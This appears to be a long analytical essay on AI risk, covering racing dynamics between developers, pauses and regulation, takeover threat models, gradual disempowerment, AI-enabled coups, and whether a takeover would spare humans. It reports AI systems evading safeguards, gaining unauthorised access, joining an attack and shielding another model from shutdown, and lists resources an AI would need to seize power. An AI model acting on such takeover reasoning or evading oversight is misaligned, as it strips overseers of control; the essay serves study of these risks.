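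3. AI understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp. They see things changing around them without knowing what is happening.

Better computer security would help a lot at level 1. At level 2, people would also need control over the factories and robots, but they could still ask the AI for its reasons and judge them. At level 3, even an obedient AI would have trouble finding out what people want. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show that it wants dinner before a walk, but that doesn't help the family choose a country.

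Some people doubt that level 3 is possible, because they think humans can eventually understand anything. Conitzer isn't sure, and knows of nobody who has worked out which level an explosion would reach. The answer matters because an AI's obedience gives people less control as they understand less of what they are ordering. At level 3, they could lose control over the course of events even if the AI never refused an instruction.

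### Conditions for an obedient explosion

The AI that starts rapid self-improvement would have to accept correction, because it will help build and check its successor. If its developers can't tell whether it accepts correction, faster progress will only increase their uncertainty.

Each step of self-improvement would have to be small enough for people to find new faults before a system could resist repair. Ord lists restrictions that would help, such as a monthly cap on capability gains and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Chan and colleagues also propose a speed limit, as well as auditors inside the companies, isolated networks for AI research and a way to shut down dangerous experiments.

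The checks would have to be as independent as possible of the system under test. Laboratories could use models from other developers, older models whose behaviour they know well, and secret tests written by people. They would also need to keep an earlier system they trust, to go back to if a later one failed. People would still have to understand enough of the work to know when to switch back, which probably rules out level 3.

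These conditions would slow the explosion. If each of 20 generations had to pass a six-month review before work on the next could begin, the reviews alone would take ten years. Five-week reviews would take just under two years in total, and one-week reviews less than five months. But with shorter reviews, people would have to leave more of the checking to AI systems, which might share the faults they were checking for.

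## Why developers might start before they can keep control

A developer that stopped for a long review of every generation of its AI could fall behind a rival that didn't. So a developer might start recursive self-improvement before it knew how to keep control, even if it thought the danger was serious. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries.

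### A game with one number

Each player either starts recursive self-improvement or holds back. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also creates a risk r, the expected damage to each player. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so each suffers 2r if both start. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
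| **A holds back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Suppose r is 3/4. If B holds back, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by holding back. A does better by starting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both start and each gets −1/2, when each could have had 0 if both had held back. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

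Some people at the FAR.AI event that Conitzer attended denied that the real situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his game, whether it is one depends on r. Starting changes A's result by 1 − r whatever B does, so A gains by starting if r is below 1. If both start, both gain when r is below 1/2 and lose when it is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither starts, whatever the other does. Critics of recursive self-improvement mostly put r well above 1. If they are right and the risks are additive, a developer that understood the danger would stop without any agreement.

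### When one fire burns down both homes

The risks may overlap instead. Conitzer imagines two tenants who both like candles and share a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable materials. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn down the whole house, so the other's add no danger. Similarly, perhaps either every process of recursive self-improvement would end humanity or none would. Both players then face the risk r only once, and a race gives each of them 1 − r.

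When r is 3/2, A gets −1/2 by starting, whatever B does. If A holds back, it gets 0 when B also holds back and −3/2 when B starts. A therefore does best by copying B. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

How much would A have to trust B? If A thinks B will start with probability q, holding back is worth −qr and starting is worth 1 − r, so A should hold back if:

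q < 1 − 1/r

A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will start is below one-third when r is 3/2, or below 90% when r is 10. Both sides can therefore hold back more easily if they fear the outcome more, or if each can check what the other is doing.

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably between these two. For example, if a second process added half as much risk as the first, a race would remain stable for r between 1 and 2, and above 2 each side would hold back whatever the other did. In all these versions, restraint by both sides is stable only if r is above 1.

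It seems odd that two tenants who feared a fire would both light candles, and Conitzer's best explanation is habit. Perhaps they had always used tiny candles, which were safe, and each kept expecting the other to light one even after the shops began selling only large ones. AI developers are likewise used to everyone building the next model.

The game gives both players the same r, but real developers disagree about the risk. One that puts r at 1/4 will start, whatever its rival believes. Conitzer also admits that there may be no single button to press, since laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, though a clearly defined red line could turn that gradual process into a deliberate decision. The value of r also need not be fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice".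 He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If he is right, they could lower r before they start, provided competition leaves them enough time.

### Pausing alone

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, says the pause was for safety and security work and came "at a real competitive cost".

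On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

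In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, neither company would have done this. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up recursive self-improvement, and the company also benefits from better security. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside had seen the original November date, that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready, and that it released new models ten days before its stock market debut on 19 November. The post accepts that the company delayed something, because the prospectus had disclosed a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

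The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone for weeks, but not that it would stay stopped while a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic has withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause. According to Tech Trenches, its next pledge, in June, applied only if every rival slowed down too. That condition makes sense in a Stag Hunt, where a player who holds back alone gets the worst result. OpenAI complains of the same problem, saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

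### Slowing down together

Pressure for a joint slowdown came partly from the companies' own staff. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used the phrase for his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

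Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

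Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and backed independent evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord is voluntary, so a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to rely on it.

A law could give companies that assurance, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Congress has passed little. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill on the dangers of AI, though the White House may not welcome one.

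Alarm among a company's leaders doesn't necessarily slow the company down either. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noticed that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

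These public statements fit a Stag Hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the leaders say they would accept limits that applied to everyone. But a company that wanted to race could easily say the same, so lobbying is a better test. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked Amodei's November essay but objected that Anthropic had so far supported just one federal bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

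### Auditors inside the companies

The 22 researchers behind September's growth estimates, who wrote in a personal capacity, want governments to act in advance. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) quotes them: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Chan and colleagues would first make the process visible by placing auditors inside the companies. The companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is progressing, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

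Amodei compares such auditors to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the Stag Hunt, their reports could make each company think its rival is less likely to be secretly racing. However, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, because the laboratories want to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, auditors would still need someone with the power to stop the work.

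### Limits on speed and capability

Amodei now wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because developers would carry on their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would give an extra year or two.

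The wait before a developer uses a new model internally could be longer and easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AI at least nine months old to help with AI research.

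OpenAI would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first would require that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that rules based on judging one model at a time can work, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This objection is strong against thresholds but weaker against compulsory waiting, because waiting slows every new model, including those that look safe.

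### An international ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI go furthest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that might last decades. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what was needed to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

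The ban would also cover some research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After five years, it would have fallen by a factor of:

3⁵ = 243

A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would then take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require approval. Unless the research stopped too, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers.

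Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, that a government could abuse its surveillance powers, and that a state might run a secret project. They answer that a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would forgo great benefits and authoritarian states might build the technology first.

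A national ban would be easier to pass but would bind fewer developers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

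In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project nevertheless argues that American developers should pause before there is an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement is probably unavoidable. In his view, an early pause would show China that the United States was serious. If China refused to negotiate and kept racing, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

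## How people could lose power, with or without a disobedient AI

If these efforts fail, a developer could lose the ability to correct one of its own AI systems. But that system would still be a program running on other people's machines, and it would need much more than disobedience to take power. People could also lose power even if every AI obeyed. They might gradually hand over their work and institutions to AI, or a small group might use obedient AI to seize a country.

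### What a disobedient AI would need

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists six conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. The AI would have to be capable, autonomous, persistent and good at strategy, have access to things that matter, and face weak safeguards. Evidence for one condition isn't evidence for the rest. For example, a high score on a mathematics test doesn't show that an AI could keep itself running for a month against its owners' wishes.

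In practice, an AI that wanted lasting power over people would need at least four things:

| What the AI would need | Why it would need it | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | To run copies of itself and improve them | Companies and governments own the large data centres, and can notice when something else is using them |
| Money | To pay for equipment and services | Banks can freeze accounts, and suppliers can refuse a customer |
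| Labour | To build, repair and move things | People can refuse or report it, and robots still need people to make and maintain them |
| Protection from shutdown | To keep the other three | Owners can cut off power and network access, and other AI systems can help look for copies |

Computing power might be the easiest of these to get, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July. But Hugging Face did cut off its attackers.

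For now, the strongest obstacle is that AI depends on people for its hardware. Chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and the factories that make them rely on suppliers in many countries. An AI that wrecked the economy would soon be unable to keep its own machines running. This protection weakens as companies automate power stations, mines and factories, which they have ordinary commercial reasons to do.

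Rival AI systems are a less certain protection. They could find security holes before an attacker did and watch for unusual activity, but they might side with other AIs instead of humans. Most of OpenAI's agents readily joined one another's attack on Hugging Face, and Gemini 3 Flash protected another model from shutdown in staged tests. A rival system adds little protection if it is a copy of the AI it guards against or readily cooperates with it.

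### A sudden takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an AI project so far ahead that none of these obstacles could stop it. He calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources that is large enough for complete world domination. A government or a company could hold one, as could an AI. The version people fear most has four steps:

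1. One laboratory's AI begins to improve itself faster than any rival's.
2. The AI has learned aims that nobody intended, but it behaves well while people could still correct it.
3. Its lead grows until no government, company or other AI could stop it.
4. It then acts on its own aims, and people can't undo what it does.

An intelligence explosion would help with the third step. Suppose that a laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which follows the same path. At today's pace, the lead is worth three months of progress. In the five-week scenario, the same 13 weeks would be worth:

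13 / 5 = 2.6 years of progress

The rival would be no further behind in time, but much further behind in ability.

Still, a lead in software doesn't come with extra factories, power stations or soldiers. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. One reason was that its leaders were reluctant to fight another world war, and an AI might not be. But they also had few bombs at first and would have had to occupy an enormous territory, and an AI would face similar practical limits.

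The plan could also fail through bad timing. Laboratories replace their models often, so an AI with unintended aims might have to choose between acting before it was strong enough and being replaced by a successor with different aims. A premature attempt would probably fail, and it would alert people to the danger. The sudden route is therefore most plausible if AI goes from weak to overwhelming within a few generations, before anybody has seen a serious attempt.

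### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even a very capable AI would gain such power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the effects of AI depend more on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, than on intelligence. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but only modern people have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI.

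Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable. For people to lose control, capable systems would then have to gain power and use it against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly use alignment to try to keep AI from turning power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent AI from gaining that power by limiting what it can access. They borrow methods from older kinds of engineering, such as giving a program only the permissions its job requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

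They also expect AI to spread slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to become much more productive, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working around electricity. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals have particular reason to be careful. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had looked accurate in testing partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, and doctors prescribe antibiotics after they suspect an infection.

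The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest adopters set the pace. Hospitals may be slow, but in one study it cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can use a new model at once, and Anthropic already relies on Claude. The paper also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, although it may offer the most direct route from intelligence to power.

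*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that superintelligence is an incoherent concept because nobody can rank minds on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that even if it's pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, both were plainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show how an AI would turn its intelligence into control, which is the harder part of Narayanan and Kapoor's challenge.

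People hold the passwords and approve the purchases, so an AI that could talk them into anything would not need to break through access controls. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They concede that AI would be much easier to control if this prediction is right, and point out that tests in which people give up a small sum don't settle the question.

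Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations would discover dangerous behaviour early. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for a clumsy AI, but less well for one that behaves differently in tests, as Anthropic's reward-seeking model could. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can use AI to detect it and inspect a model's internal workings. The incidents of 2026 support their remedy, but give less support to their confidence. Stricter limits on access would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but one of the most experienced developers in the world had failed to impose them.

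Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles past technologies. Slow adoption would give people time to respond to a rogue system, but it would protect them much less if the danger came from adoption itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI ever rebelled. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. A state that wants taxes and soldiers, for example, has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because it has always been there,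 and it would shrink as AI took over their work.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People spend their wages on things they want, such as coffee, so companies have a reason to produce them. If AI did the work, less money would reach people as wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

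States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive to its citizens. It would also need fewer human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it would usually disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of machines helping to preserve a cultural pattern. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

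People could lose power without anyone wanting that to happen. Suppose one shipping company has managers approve every decision its AI makes, and a competitor lets its AI decide alone. If the competitor is faster and cheaper, the first company must copy it or lose its customers. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Each AI follows its owner's instructions, and each owner has a sensible reason for giving them, but together they produce an economy that nobody chose, in which people make fewer of the decisions.

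Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have a shrinking say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. As an invented example, suppose that an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units a year while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 6%:

Before: 0.60 × 100 = 60

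After: 0.06 × 1,000 = 60

Workers earn as much as before in total, but the share of the economy they direct has fallen to a tenth of what it was. If AI companies also bid up land and energy prices tenfold, the same wages buy only a tenth as much of each. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain of events, in which AI displaces workers and people eventually can't afford to survive.

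Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Voters might therefore see little reason to object to automation during the years when objecting would be easiest.

An obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income. That would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the safety of the economy would then rely on the state behaving well. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. As a start, they suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision.

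The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may even act on what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy leads customers to empty a sound bank. Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of a technological singularity could cause a social upheaval before one arrived.

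He is right that a long decline without serious opposition is unlikely, but whether opposition would succeed depends on when it came. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising works partly because soldiers hesitate. If people resisted while the economy and the army still needed them, they could change the outcome, but the same protest twenty years later might achieve nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which the opposition would have to overcome too.

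Narayanan and Kapoor see another check on this loss of power. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But they admit that if people had to approve every decision, they would either do so without real review or lose out to a less safe competitor. This check would also weaken as AI got better at following instructions, because companies would gain less by paying people to watch it.

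Sienicki and Sienicki count handing work over to AI as permanent disempowerment only when people have lost all realistic means of taking the decisions back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost little if its engineers can switch to another system next week. But if a country's tax office, courts and army all run on AI that no living official understands, the country might be unable to switch even though it has the right to.

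### A coup with obedient machines

In gradual disempowerment, almost everybody loses influence, but a small group could also use AI to take power from everybody else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must keep government offices open, and any of them can refuse, hesitate or warn somebody. If AI could do their jobs, the leaders of a coup would no longer need them.

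To seize power with AI, a small group would need systems good enough to replace much of an army, a police force or a civil service, and would then have to make those systems serve it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider three ways this could happen. A head of state or company might openly make AI systems loyal to him personally. Insiders at a laboratory might secretly train a loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopted. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out the seizure. Once in power, the group would be hard to remove. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials under firm control don't build followings of their own. AI surveillance could also stop a protest before it began.

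A coup of this kind could fail for several reasons. Machines might not yet control enough of the armed forces, or rival groups and foreign governments might have AI of similar ability. Building a secret loyalty into a model would require people with access to its training, and one of them could reveal it. Auditors might also find it, though developers' checks have already missed serious faults that nobody was trying to hide.

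The plotters could also lose control of their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it with the job and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI instead took over a country and handed it to the plotters as ordered, everyone else there would lose their freedom, even though, as the commenter observes, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

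More obedient AI would make such a coup easier, though it would make a takeover by the AI itself harder. It would make little difference to gradual disempowerment, because each system is already doing what its owner asks. Obedience therefore protects humanity only from AI with aims of its own. Protection from the other two dangers depends on who gives the orders and whether other people can still overrule them.

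One safeguard against a coup would be AI that refuses clearly unlawful orders, even from its own developer. Such an AI could still be corrigible, but plotters who could retrain it by themselves could remove the refusal. So changing a powerful AI would have to require agreement among several people or institutions that didn't all answer to the same leader. They would also need to be able to agree quickly when the AI itself was the danger.

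## Whether people would survive under AI control

If those safeguards fail and AI systems that nobody can correct take power, they might kill everyone, kill most people, or let people live with no say over their future. The outcome would depend on what the systems gained by killing people and whether they cared about people even slightly.

### All, almost all, or nobody

Sienicki and Sienicki count only the death of every living human as extinction. They treat an irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate outcome, in which some people may survive but humanity permanently loses the ability to build a viable future. Permanent disempowerment could happen even if people stayed alive and prosperous. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a less strict category, events that would kill "all or almost all humans". It presents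 these events as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

Whether an AI disaster kills everyone or almost everyone matters, because survivors might recover if the AI let them. A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, though for nearly everyone alive today it would be no better than extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that predicting human extinction requires a separate argument. People live in scattered places and in very different conditions, and some would adapt to almost any disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would adapt, and evidence that AI could crash the financial system or start a regional war isn't enough.

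### What an AI could gain by killing people

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in humanity wouldn't leave people alone, as many expect it would. One reason he gives is that people and other living things are a resource. By his own rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun provides far more energy in total, but an AI could use both. If it built collectors all around the Sun, they would block its light and the Earth would freeze.

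People could also be a threat to a superintelligence, because they might build another one that could seriously rival it. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all indefinitely. Paul Christiano, in a comment on the post, replies that a very powerful AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from people for less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter imagines several AI guards for each human, and thinks they would need few resources compared with feeding the human.

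The threat people pose to an AI gives a weak AI a much stronger reason to kill them than it gives a strong one. An AI still fighting for control might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill those it couldn't reliably watch. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) makes a similar point and adds that earlier, failed takeover attempts could kill many people too.

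Industrial growth could kill people even if no one intended it. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat, so enough industry would make the Earth too hot to live on, even without fossil fuels. Christiano considers climate damage a more plausible and much more important danger than a blocked Sun.

He also thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between AI systems. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by expanding a few days later. But if several AIs are competing for the same resources, a few days could determine which of them gets the most, and an AI that slowed down to protect people might lose. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right, a fast intelligence explosion would make a takeover easier but remove one of the main reasons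 for killing people afterwards.

### Trade, sympathy and fear of being watched

An AI's need for human labour would protect people only until machines could do the work. Some people hope trade would protect humanity for longer. They cite the economic law of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky works through an example of trade between two countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

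The law of comparative advantage shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but not that trading is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Soares observes that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

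An AI might similarly keep people alive because it liked them. Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent species so far, care a little about creatures too weak to bargain with. He thinks AIs could end up with some concern for people too, because developers train them to imitate people and reward them for treating people well. Soares answers that a model can write as a caring person would without caring. An AI could also learn something worse than indifference from human culture, as when GPT-4o talked like a fictional villain after being trained on insecure code.

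Finally, the AI might spare people in the hope that someone else would reward it. It might one day meet a stronger civilisation that wanted humans kept alive, or it might suspect that its victory was a simulation run by someone who would reward mercy. Greenblatt notes that only a few powerful beings anywhere would have to care about human survival for this to work, although the AI would have to take such possibilities seriously. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but most people who ask whether an AI would leave them alone don't mean this.

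### The price of Earth's sunlight

All these motives for sparing people become more plausible if sparing them is cheap. The sunlight is easy to price. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, the light has spread out over a sphere of area 4πd². The planet therefore receives this share of the Sun's output:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this is:

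(6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share of the energy to leave a gap for the Earth. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take more.

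Greenblatt thinks an AI that protected people would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight, because it would have to build more slowly or more carefully on Earth. The universe is expanding, so each day of delay puts a little more of it permanently out of reach. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that even if the AI preserved the whole planet, it would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually use.

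An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive in a way that used fewer resources than preserving the planet. It could let the oceans boil and keep people in a shelter. It could use even less by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, which Greenblatt thinks might take around a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as survival only if those people would accept it.

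### Zero concern and very little concern

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies with the example of Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to.

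Soares makes the same argument about an AI with no concern for people. However little it gained by using the Earth, it would lose nothing it valued. Suppose that c is the cost of sparing people and w is the value the AI places on their survival, both as a share of everything it could obtain. It spares them, other things being equal, if:

w > c

If w is zero, keeping people alive isn't worth any resources, however few. But if w is one millionth and c is one billionth, people's survival is worth a thousand times the resources it takes. Christiano therefore thinks Soares should have focused on whether an AI would care a tiny amount. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend more than this on many minor causes, including respect for gods they don't believe in. He doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would have no such preferences.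 He puts a takeover that kills billions at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

Yudkowsky argues that AI companies wouldn't stop at an AI with no interest in using all the sunlight, because they want systems that work hard on difficult problems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Greenblatt adds that if several AIs held power and only some wanted to expand, those AIs would do so unless the others stopped them or reached an agreement with them.

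Soares accepts that an AI would need only a little concern for people for them to survive. He disputes how likely it is to have the right kind, and thinks instilling even a little would be almost as hard as solving alignment. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might act on that concern by replacing people with something it preferred. He compares this to humans who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

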